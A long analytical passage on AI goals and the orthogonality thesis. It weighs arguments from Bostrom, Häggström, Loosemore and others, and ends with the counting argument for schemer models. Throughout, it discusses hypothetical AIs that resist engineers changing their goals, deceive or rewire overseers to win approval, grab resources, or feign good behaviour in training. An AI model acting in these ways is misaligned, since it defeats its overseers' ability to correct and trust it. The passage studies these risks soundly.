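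Extending the argument to predecessors looks weak. A paperclip maximiser has reason to want its successors to share its goal, because they will go on making paperclips, but what its predecessors wanted has no such effect on the number of paperclips. Suppose a woman learns that her great-grandparents had nine children so that somebody would carry on a feud. She now knows more about where she came from, but that alone gives her no reason to take up the feud. Petersen could reply that her goals are already settled, while the machine is still working out what its goal is and has nothing better to consult. That is plausible for a machine designed to learn its goal from people, but a machine with some other way of filling in the details of its goal might not consult them.

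Petersen also admits that his argument would not apply if engineers specified a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and left the machine nothing to learn about its goal. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, approach the question differently. They don't try to prove that a superintelligence would be good. They argue that the usual case for expecting disaster trades on two meanings of "intelligence". They set the case out as follows:

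1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could drive our species to extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, but to a greater degree. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid. For example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it does not follow that no feather can be dark.

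The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, a machine that far exceeds people in every field should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them, as people can. Müller and Cannon think that someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. They conclude that the orthogonality thesis would then need substantial new arguments.

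Now suppose the intelligence in question is instrumental. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody, because they deal only with the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider the world outside the game and recognise that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. A program that could think like the general would have more than instrumental intelligence. They ask why a program that can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent could never arrive at the thought that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

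They consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, on which no goal is better than any other, so the machine has no better goal to discover. They complain that people who warn about AI rarely state or defend this assumption, and that it would make "risk" depend on whose ethics you hold. The other is that the machine might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it would need its own defence, and that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but add that very capable instrumental AI could still do great damage and that they might be wrong.

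### What Häggström's reply leaves open

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal. A machine that is very good at finding means to its goal will consider switches, electricity and human psychology, because they all affect whether it succeeds. Müller and Cannon's own example seems to support him. Their general may abandon a battle that the soldier would have kept fighting, but she does it to win the war.

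He also thinks they use "accessible" in two senses when they ask which thoughts a machine could have. It can mean that the machine can consider a thought, or that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can. But being intelligent also means not believing false things, so a cleverer machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

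Whether a superintelligent machine would accept that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what "utility" means. If it means games of Go won, the claim is false, and the machine will reject it because it is intelligent. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the claim may well be true and the machine can work that out, but it has no evident reason to care. The claim would change what the machine did only if there were an objective standard that motivates every intelligent agent, so the argument again depends on the three disputed premises about morality.

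The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable, narrow final goal, which the moral objection denies.

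The charge that the argument is invalid therefore seems to fail. One meaning of "intelligence", broad skill at planning, fits both premises, and the claim about loss of control does not require a machine to be moved by ethics. The remaining disagreement is whether the premise about goals is true for minds that think as widely as ours. Müller and Cannon can point out that people question their ends. Häggström can reply that people do so because they are unsure what their ends are, and he suspects that our search for the meaning of life is a sign of confusion rather than superior intelligence.

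Some positions fall between the orthogonality thesis and the moral objection. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that one could picture a machine's goal as changing until it becomes stable. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal could be stable, while only one could be if the moral objection is right. There might instead be a few dozen stable goals, and designers would then need to start the machine with a goal that leads to a good one.

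Häggström treats the moral objection as possibly correct, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. With Petersen's figure, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from a machine with bad goals would fall to 7 per cent.

### Would reflection change a final goal?

A superintelligence could clearly think about its final goal, but Häggström considers it an open question how often it would do so. He expects that it would rarely change the goal because, as Bostrom argues, it would judge any replacement by how many paperclips it would lead to.

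People are an obvious counterexample, since they often revise their aims. Dung suggests that the right comparison is with basic drives such as hunger, which people don't reason themselves out of. Hunger strikers do override their hunger, but for the sake of something else they care about. Dung also suggests that people and machines may differ in this respect. Bostrom gives a subtler case, a couple who don't much like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. They may be choosing to change their final goals, or they may already want to become people who love someone in that way.

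Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an artificial agent might deliberately change a final goal. The first is signalling, as when a machine rewrites its goal so that Alice will trust it to pay for her wire. Second, others may have preferences about the agent's goals, and it may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Third, it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Fourth, storing a goal takes up memory. Suppose part of the machine's goal concerns paperclips in zero gravity. If this part has one chance in ten million of ever affecting a decision, and would then be worth a thousand extra paperclips, its expected value is a ten-thousandth of a paperclip. The machine would do better to delete it and use the memory for something else.

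In three of these cases, the machine changes its goal without evaluating whether the goal was worth having. The exception is the agent with a goal about its own goals. Designers could build a machine of this kind, with the goal of having whatever final goal is best, but they would also have to give it a way to identify that goal.

Häggström's most vivid example is one of coercion. A more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It demands that the captive adopt its own goal. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it along with every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. Suppose that refusing would leave no paperclips at all:

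EU(refuse) = 0

EU(obey) = 10^17

The captive's last decision as a paperclip maximiser is to rewrite its goal, which is an excellent choice for producing paperclips. Häggström notes that this decision depends on the captive's theory of rational choice. According to functional decision theory, a recent and controversial proposal, an agent should choose as if its choice determined every accurate prediction of what it will do. Such an agent might refuse, because nobody gains by threatening an agent that predictably never gives in.

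These cases all assume that an agent normally has good reason to keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires an agent to do so. An agent is irrational about means if it fails to take a necessary step towards a goal it has. The paper argues that an agent that drops the goal of making paperclips never fails in this way, because it has not yet failed before it drops the goal, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

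A critic in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong replied that AIs may well have preferences that protect themselves. Such an agent scores the whole future by the values it has now:

E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is how much the agent values that state by its present standards, and E is the average over what might happen. A second kind of agent could score each moment by the values it will have at that moment, which would replace V₀ with Vₜ. Suppose engineers want to change each agent's goal from paperclips to staples, and each would make a million of whichever it was pursuing. The first agent resists, as Bostrom's machine would. The second scores a million staples as highly as a million paperclips, so it has no reason to object. It might even welcome a goal that was easier to satisfy, such as wanting the sky to be blue.

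The critic expects people to build agents with fixed standards, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't. If so, the timing problem corrects a claim about what rationality demands, but it doesn't make the paperclip maximiser any more willing to change its goal. One of the paper's authors wrote in the same discussion that moral beliefs can also be a reason to keep a goal. An agent that thinks cruelty is wrong might refuse to become cruel for that reason alone. An argument that all intelligent agents will preserve their goals can't rely on this, because it also has to cover agents with no moral beliefs.

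## Whether human-like motivation avoids the problem

Bostrom's argument for stable goals may not apply to people, because they may have no top goal. A machine with human-like motivation might therefore avoid the paperclip scenario. It would have many competing drives whose strength depended on the situation, as hunger, sociability and sleepiness do in people, and it might never devote itself to any one thing.

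Bostrom advised designers to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal. But a badly chosen goal would be just as stable as a good one, and some critics think the paperclip maximiser is dangerous mainly because it has an explicit goal at all.

### Motives a machine might inherit

In 2012 Bostrom described human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had the same types of cell in the same arrangement. An intelligent alien would probably be much less like either of them, but because it evolved, it might well still care about food, injury, its young or its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

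Bostrom allowed that some superintelligences might have human-like goals. Engineers might one day scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working simulation of it on a computer, which researchers call whole brain emulation. The resulting mind might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after engineers had enhanced it into a superintelligence. Bostrom's critics go further and expect something like human motivation in any mind capable enough to be dangerous.

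### Two ways to build a mind

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Loosemore (2014) argues that the machines in the disaster stories could not work. His title refers to a story in which a machine instructed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. In a version from MIRI, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

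Loosemore thinks people believe such stories because they imagine only one kind of AI, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". It stores knowledge as statements such as "dopamine causes pleasure", built from separate symbols that each have a clear meaning. It gives each statement a degree of truth and derives new statements by logical rules. A separate module holds its goals, which are written as the same kind of statement. This module breaks each goal into smaller steps and picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

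He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they reach a state that satisfies as many weak constraints as possible. A constraint is weak if the system can violate it with some penalty. Reading works roughly like this. If a smudged letter could be an H or an A, a reader sees an H in "T_E" and an A in "C_T", usually without noticing the ambiguity. The shape of the smudge, the neighbouring letters and the sense of the sentence all affect what she sees, but none determines it alone.

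In Loosemore's preferred design, motivation would work the same way as thought. Suppose a machine has to improve life in a care home, and each consideration can contribute only up to a maximum score.

| Consideration | Maximum | Dopamine drip | Garden and more visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents feel pleasure | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Residents agree to the plan | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Residents can move about | 3 | 0 | 3 |
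| Families approve | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 12 |

A machine that considered only pleasure would choose the drip, by 5 to 3, but one that weighed everything would choose the garden, by 12 to 5, and a mistake about any one consideration would not change its choice. A real network would not add up scores like this, and Loosemore says explicit calculations of utility would play no pivotal role in it. But the sums show that the protection depends on each score having a maximum. If pleasure had no maximum and a strong enough drip could earn 50, the drip would win by 50 to 12.

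Loosemore argues for his design by pointing out that nobody has built a general intelligence on purely logical lines, whereas about seven billion people already work as what he calls swarm relaxation systems. He admits in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay from 2015, that nobody has built a complete artificial mind to his design either. The comparison still has some force. Today's language models are neural networks with no goal module in their program, so in that respect they are closer to his design than to the logical one.

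### The charge of infallibility

Loosemore's main argument concerns what happens when the programmers object to the drip. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The machine concludes that a dopamine drip is the best way to make people happy.
2. Its programmers tell it that this conclusion comes from a mistake in its design.
3. The machine carries on, which it would do only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question.
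4. A superintelligence would know that its conclusions can be wrong.
5. A machine that knew this and still treated its conclusions as beyond question would contain a glaring contradiction, so it could not be superintelligent.

Loosemore calls the machine's refusal to question itself the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He is surely right that a superintelligence would know its limits. It would know that abstract concepts have blurred edges, that new evidence can overturn old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a search early, at a point that can affect the answer. In the 2015 version, he adds that a machine that ignored these limits when deciding about the drip would presumably have ignored them throughout its development, and so would never have become clever.

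The argument is weakest in claiming that the machine would carry on only if it believed itself infallible. Programmers can object that it is wrong about the facts or that it has the wrong goal. A machine that wants people to feel pleasure for as long as possible has good reason to listen if they show that the drip will cause fatal infections. But if they say that they never wanted pleasure to override everything else, it can agree completely and still proceed, because their objection doesn't show any mistake in how it pursues its goal.

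Loosemore says that Omohundro's basic AI drives also rest on the doctrine, because nothing else could make a machine so single-minded. But Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources precisely because it doubts itself.

Loosemore also predicts that a logical machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system. It would put its "checking code", which compares its plans with what its programmers say they intended, in the most secure place possible. In the 2015 version, the engineers get the machine to help with the redesign long before it has access to any dopamine. In his abstract, Loosemore says only that the result would be "(probably) safer", but he concludes that the checking code would always prevail, so that even the worst-designed logical machine would never behave like the machines in the stories.

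A machine might well replace a rigid way of reasoning with a better one, since better reasoning helps with almost any goal. But it would have just as much reason to keep its goal unchanged. It would strengthen the checking code only if it already cared what its programmers intended.

### Tiny smiling faces

Loosemore takes much of his material from an older dispute. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, it began when Bill Hibbard proposed in a book that superintelligent machines should maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how such a machine would recognise happiness. Programmers might train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and make its output the machine's goal. The network might put a tiny molecular picture of a smile in the same class as a real one. The machine would seem to work well during development, but once it could build things molecule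 by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces.

Hibbard replied that this machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore quotes this reply with approval.

The contradiction disappears if the machine has two ways of classifying faces. Its general knowledge, which it uses to make predictions, can distinguish pictures from people. Its goal depends on the network that the programmers trained, which may be much cruder. Suppose that network scores a real smile at 0.98 and a molecular one at only 0.10. A 70-kilogram person supplies one smile, while the same mass of carbon would make 7 × 10^21 molecular faces, each containing half a million atoms and weighing about 10^-20 kilograms.

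Score from one smiling person = 0.98

Score from the same mass of tiny faces = 0.10 × 7 × 10^21 = 7 × 10^20

The tiny faces easily get a higher total score, even though the network scores each one as a poor likeness. To prevent this, the network would have to score each face below about 1.4 × 10^-22 and score everything else the machine might build just as strictly.

Yudkowsky argued that a million training pictures might not include a molecular smile, in which case the network might accept one. Even if the programmers excluded every tiny face and doll, the machine would still produce as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

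Yudkowsky called it an extremely good idea to have the machine check with its programmers as a safeguard, but he warned that they could get the checking code wrong too. If the machine's goal were to make the programmers as satisfied as possible with its code, the best way to do that might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. In the 2015 version, he says that Yudkowsky has ranked efficiency above every other instruction without saying so, and that designers could easily rank it lower.

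He is right that the rewiring isn't inevitable. A rule against doing anything the programmers have not approved differs from a goal of getting as much approval as possible, and only the goal gives the machine a reason to tamper with them. But the rule is harder to write than he suggests. A builder who needs planning permission can describe a three-storey extension as a "garden room" and get genuine approval. A machine that needed its programmers' consent would have a similar reason to describe its plans misleadingly, and its designers would have to specify how much persuasion to allow.

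### Knowing without caring

The main reply to Loosemore is that a machine could understand what people meant and not care. A commenter on Loosemore's 2015 essay gave an example in which programmers write a definition of benevolence, B001, and make it the machine's goal. Their definition is slightly wrong, and a different one, B002, would have captured what they meant. A superintelligent machine would notice the difference, but the commenter asked why it would switch to B002 when it would expect to achieve less of B001 by doing so.

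Loosemore answered that by "benevolence" he had meant the ordinary human kind, and that the commenter was repeating a position his essay had already refuted. This doesn't explain why the machine would switch. Another commenter accused him of equivocation, and the charge seems fair, because the machine has no contradictory beliefs on either reading of the word. If "benevolence" means B001, the machine is right that the drip is benevolent, and if it has its ordinary meaning, nothing in the story requires the machine to think so.

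Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction between knowing and caring. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from If Anyone Builds It, they reject the idea that an AI would wipe out humanity by continuing its task like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that people wanted something different.

Loosemore's criticism is stronger against the "Golem Genie" of Muehlhauser and Helm, whom he quotes, than against a machine that understands perfectly well what people mean. The genie is an imaginary being with enormous power that recognises only precise rules and values, which raises the question of how anything so literal-minded became so powerful.

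One kind of machine would respond to the programmers' protest as Loosemore expects. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, repeat three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from people's choices. Suppose such a machine scores the drip at 10 if people really want it and at −100 if they don't, and is initially 95 per cent sure that they do.

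EU(drip) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Then the programmers object, and its confidence falls to 10 per cent.

EU(drip) = 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × (−100) = −89

If doing nothing scores 0, the machine abandons the drip. A machine with the goal B001 could learn the same thing about people's wishes, but its total for the drip would not change. So the programmers' protest stops only a machine that already has roughly the right kind of goal.

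### Can goals and knowledge stay apart?

Loosemore's better answer concerns design. The B001 story requires a machine with two notions of kindness, a subtle one for understanding people and a crude one for deciding what to do. In a swarm relaxation system, he expects motivation to use the same mechanisms as thought, so the machine's values would depend on a large amount of context. Engineers who gave a mind a rich understanding of happiness and then made it act on a smile detector would be making an extra effort to build a worse machine.

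This is a reasonable expectation about competent engineers who can choose how a mind represents its goals. But a mind can use the same mechanisms for beliefs and values without valuing everything it understands. People are Loosemore's own example of swarm relaxation, and they often understand wishes they don't share. A con artist, for example, may understand what a widow hopes for better than her children do, and use that knowledge to empty her bank account.

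Contraception is a closer parallel. A couple who use it may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but knowing this doesn't make them want children. A machine could likewise understand the training that shaped its goals and still act on the goals themselves, even if its goals and its knowledge ran on the same network. For the machine to be kind, its rich concept of kindness would have to guide its choices as well as its predictions.

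### What evolution built in

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* explains why values and intelligence are so intertwined in living things. An animal that relied on natural selection alone to correct its mistakes would die before the correction took effect. Animals therefore evolved internal substitutes, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More advanced selectors act earlier, as when a walker sees a thorn bush and goes round it without touching the thorns.

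People have many of these selectors, and according to the paper, nothing combines their outputs into a single score. The selectors often conflict, as when a hungry person eats freely, then remembers when less hungry that she meant to lose weight. The paper describes this inconsistency as useful because competing concerns restrain extreme plans.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also argues that a mind with one overriding goal could not cope with the real world, because no agent can examine everything that might turn out to be relevant. This is known as the frame problem. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to examine. Outside chess, there is even more to consider. A paperclip maximiser that set out to eliminate every obstacle would have to consider termites in its wooden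 beams, then rust when it switched to metal, then decay when it switched to concrete. Living things cope because their values direct their attention to what matters. The paper concludes that intelligence cannot work without such values.

Chess is an awkward example for this conclusion, because programs whose only goal is to win now play it better than any human. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Deep Blue beat the world champion with a very fast search and a fairly simple way of scoring positions, without any passion for chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest current programs, adds a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead. The network helps the program concentrate on promising moves, much as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says values must, but only for the sake of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice whatever tends to affect the supply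 of paperclips.

The open world is much harder than chess, so success at chess doesn't prove that a machine with one goal would cope there. But the machine could be dangerous without foreseeing everything that might go wrong, because it would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also gives a reason to doubt that evolved motives would be safe. Natural selection makes organisms compete for resources, so it promotes selfishness and a drive to dominate, to which the paper attributes wars and coups. The paper's optimism about AI depends on AI having no such history, so that language models can absorb human values from text without the drive to dominate. A faithful copy of a human mind, which Loosemore would count as a swarm relaxation system, would have that drive too.

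### Starting from mammals

Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis but still want to build machines with human-like values. They distinguish anthropomorphic bias, the assumption that any AI will resemble people, from anthropomorphic design, which means deliberately giving a particular AI important features of the human mind. They consider the assumption a mistake but think the design may be necessary for safety.

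One of their examples is a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious, fails to recognise that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. Designers could never list every such fact, so the robot would have to learn what people value by watching them. It would need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes while learning if it started with roughly correct assumptions.

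Sarma and Hay propose taking those assumptions from neuroscience. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven describe as common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A robot that started by assuming that people form attachments and grieve when they lose them would need very few hints about the cat.

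They also suggest that some conflicts between people's values are really conflicts between the positions people take. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, both may be happy with Thai. A machine that understood the underlying values might find many such solutions, though it would have a harder time with two people who both wanted to be in charge.

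The seven systems include rage and fear as well as care. That may not matter if the robot uses them only to understand people, since a nurse can recognise a patient's panic without feeling it. But Sarma and Hay also imagine an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which suggests that the AI would have these drives itself. Even care is selective in mammals, as when a lioness looks after her own cubs by feeding them other animals' young.

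### Human-like and good are different

A human-like machine would almost certainly not want to fill space with paperclips, but it could want other terrible things. An emulation of Shirō Ishii, who experimented on prisoners, would have human motives. Few people would choose to copy him, so ordinary ambition is probably the more realistic worry. Most ambitious people do limited harm because they need allies, grow old and have rivals who can stop them. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that artificial minds are easy to copy. Two hundred copies of one ambitious official could run a ministry without the colleagues who normally restrain him.

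A copy of a good person's brain would be a better starting point, but it might not stay good. Bostrom warns that uploading, or later operation and enhancement, could easily corrupt its goals. If each upgrade independently had a 1 per cent chance of damaging something important, the chance of getting through fifty unharmed would be 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Speed alone might change a person. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, an hour's wait would feel like six weeks, and even a patient person might lose sympathy with people who took that long to answer.

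Human-like motivation also offers less protection against goal drift. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals change, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. An emulation of a kind person might become less kind over the years without deciding to, and might see no reason to resist the change.

### Would one drive take over?

A mind that starts with many drives might not keep them all. Bostrom notes that human goals can be inconsistent and that some people might want to change theirs to make them more consistent. People can do this only slowly. A smoker who wants to quit may fight the craving for months, but a machine that could edit its own workings might delete an unwanted drive in a second.

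The outcome could depend on which drive was strongest when the machine first learned to edit itself. If it was ambition, the machine might remove its laziness and its reluctance to hurt rivals, and it would then have no motive to restore them. A machine driven mainly by compassion might remove its cruelty instead.

A machine might leave much of the inconsistency alone. A clever bookmaker can exploit someone whose probabilities don't add up by offering her bets that each look good and together guarantee a loss. But Bostrom points out that she loses little if she never bets, and that consistency takes mental effort. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that a superintelligence would need its many values to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world.

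A mind can also be perfectly consistent without being single-minded. Suppose it values friendship and music and has 16 hours to divide between them. Its utility is √f + √m, where f and m are the hours spent on friendship and music, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before.

All on music: √0 + √16 = 4

Half on each: √8 + √8 ≈ 5.7

Suppose an AI has two goals and values its work on each at the square root of the hours it spends. With 16 hours, it does best by spending eight on each, for a total of √8 + √8 ≈ 5.7, so it has no reason to become obsessed with either. But if it could run a second copy of itself and had 32 hours, its total would rise to √16 + √16 = 8. It would therefore have a reason to acquire another computer and the electricity to run it, just as a paperclip maximiser would. Having several goals doesn't stop a mind from taking what other people need. The mind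 would have to care about those people enough for their loss to outweigh its gain.

### Which version of the thesis is at stake

None of this refutes the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, which says only that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist. If Loosemore's charge of contradiction had succeeded, it would have ruled out such agents among logic-based machines, though perhaps not among others. Armstrong's narrower version is not refuted either, because it is also a claim about which agents could exist.

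If *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right about the frame problem, an agent with a single odd goal would think less well than one with a rich set of values, whatever its task. That would count against the equal-difficulty version. Sarma and Hay concede only that a goal constrains the abilities an agent needs. For example, a machine that finds families' favourite photographs needs skill with images but not computer algebra. The equal-difficulty version already allows for this kind of difficulty because it comes from the task.

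The objection is strongest against the buildability and likelihood versions. If copying a brain were the only workable route to superintelligence, people might be unable to build a paperclip maximiser without the kind of mental surgery that Armstrong imagined on his charity worker. And if the easiest minds to build had values as rich and sensitive to context as their beliefs, fewer of the machines people built would pursue something as crude as a count of smiles.

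Swarm relaxation alone would not refute the buildability version, however, because it describes how a mind holds its goals, not what those goals are. A network could weigh thousands of weak constraints with great sensitivity to context, yet have none that concerned people. The constraints could all be about paperclips, such as their springiness, their shine and how firmly they grip twenty sheets.

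## Whether training would produce a paperclip-like goal

A network could hold thousands of constraints about paperclips, but something would have to put them there. In 2012 Bostrom thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Developers have since built AIs that joke and apologise rather like people, without first building a highly intelligent one that cared only about a goal as simple as counting sand.

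### Why simple goals looked easier

Bostrom's claim makes sense if a programmer has to write the goal out. A short program can calculate the digits of pi, and its author can check every line. Suppose she then tries to list what people value and reaches 300 items, such as friendship, privacy and not being lied to. She also has to specify how they trade off against each other. If each pair needs its own rule, she needs 44,850 rules (300 × 299 / 2) before she considers any three values together. A paperclip goal is harder to write than a pi goal, because the machine has to recognise a paperclip, but a rough paperclip detector is still much easier to write than a theory of what matters in human life.

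Slate Star Codex's 2016 essay *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* calls this way of thinking the engineer's perspective. In this view, a paperclip maximiser might use a neural network to recognise paperclips, but its desire for them would come from a separate part that looked more like ordinary code. The essay contrasts this with a biologist's perspective, which is close to Loosemore's. The brain uses similar cells for seeing, thinking and wanting, so engineers who have imitated seeing may need only small changes to imitate wanting.

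The essay also compares learning morality with learning the word "bird". A mother points at a sparrow and then a raven, and perhaps mentions later that a bat isn't a bird. Her child can soon sort most animals correctly, though he couldn't define the word. People may learn what "unfair" means in a similar way, in which case nobody has to write the 44,850 rules. The essay describes all this as uninformed speculation, but part of it has since proved correct, as language models learn from text to recognise tact, cruelty and broken promises without a programmer defining any of them.

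A developer who wants a considerate assistant can reward considerate answers, and the network already has a concept of considerateness. A developer who wants an agent that cares only about paperclips has to remove many other dispositions, including the agent's readiness to help with a sonnet and its reluctance to help with a poisoning. Anthropic reports that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

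Bostrom's comparison suits goals that people write by hand, but it looks wrong for behaviour that machines learn from human text. It could still be right about final goals, because a model might understand kindness very well and use that understanding only to predict what a kind person would write. Human-like dispositions also include many that no developer wants.

### How a strange goal could get in

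A machine could end up with a strange final goal because someone programmed the goal in, because the machine learned it from a narrow reward, or because the machine learned a proxy that matched the intended goal only during training.

An engineer can write a goal into a program only if some part of the program holds goals, and a language model has no such part. A user can type "make as many paperclips as possible", but a model that obeys is following an instruction, and would presumably stop if the user typed something else. An engineer could get closer by putting the model inside a larger program with a fixed way of scoring plans. In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate several ways to carry out an operation. A second network estimates how likely each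 plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

If the second network wrongly rates one in every million plans as having almost no risk, a system that considers 100 plans has about a 0.01 per cent chance of coming across such a plan. If it considers ten million, the chance is above 99.99 per cent, and the system will probably choose that plan. Belrose and Pope expect the chosen plan to be something like cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. They don't expect a plot to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the records of past lawsuits would make blackmail score especially well. Their argument is reassuring if the score depends on the wording of old plans, but a score that accurately predicted lawsuits might well favour the plot.

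Training on a narrow reward has other problems. Developers might train an agent in simulated factories and score it only on paperclips, but the agent need not come to want what the score measures, as Turner argued about reward in general. It might just learn habits that suit those factories. An agent that had only worked with wire and presses would also know nothing about governments or electricity markets, and could hardly take over the world. Developers could supply that knowledge by starting from a language model, but the paperclip training would then have to gradually remove the many human concepts and dispositions already in the network.

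The stand-in goal is more worrying, because developers can reward exactly the right behaviour and still produce a program that pursues the stand-in. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which a program learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. The problem went away when the coin appeared in random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes. The commenter notes that this fix wasn't guaranteed to work, because the program could have learned some strange rule that also fit those episodes.

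The repair depends on somebody thinking to move the coin. That is easy in a game with one coin, but the developers of a general assistant may not know which features of its training always occurred together.

To produce a paperclip maximiser, a stand-in goal must also concern the outside world, have no natural limit, and outweigh all the machine's other goals. The program that kept moving to the right had a habit that did not extend beyond the screen. Slate Star Codex makes a similar point about people, who can want sex without sacrificing everything else to it. A machine that wanted paperclips in that way might simply be good at making them.

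### The counting argument

Many writers expect training to produce a strange goal because there are so many possible strange goals. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general pattern. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that its goal will come from a vast space of goals, only a tiny part of which is compatible with our survival.

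The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has given an argument that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. A model that behaves well because it wants what its developers want must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. An agent that wanted paperclips would have the same reason to pass its tests as one that wanted the digits of pi. Far more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

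Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. Suppose a network trains on 992 of these problems. The number of rules that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Networks that train on these problems generalise to new ones, even though only one of these rules is addition and nearly all the others give nonsense on the remaining problems. If every rule were equally likely to be learned, a network would have essentially no chance of learning to add.

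Belrose and Pope report an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which showed that networks can represent the bad rules. The researchers trained networks on a different task with an extra reward for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of them had weights close to those of a good network, but ordinary training instead produced a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new examples.

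Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how you divide up the outcomes. For a die roll, the chance of a six is one in six if you count each face as an outcome, but a half if you count only "six" and "not six". They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

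Their parody shows that a count alone predicts very little about training, but it gives much weaker support to a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. Networks learn addition because training favours simple rules, and a bad goal can be simple too. One commenter on their essay argues that counting and simplicity describe the same thing in two ways. On this view, a design that amounts to "pursue whatever goal happens to be here" is compatible with any goal and is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

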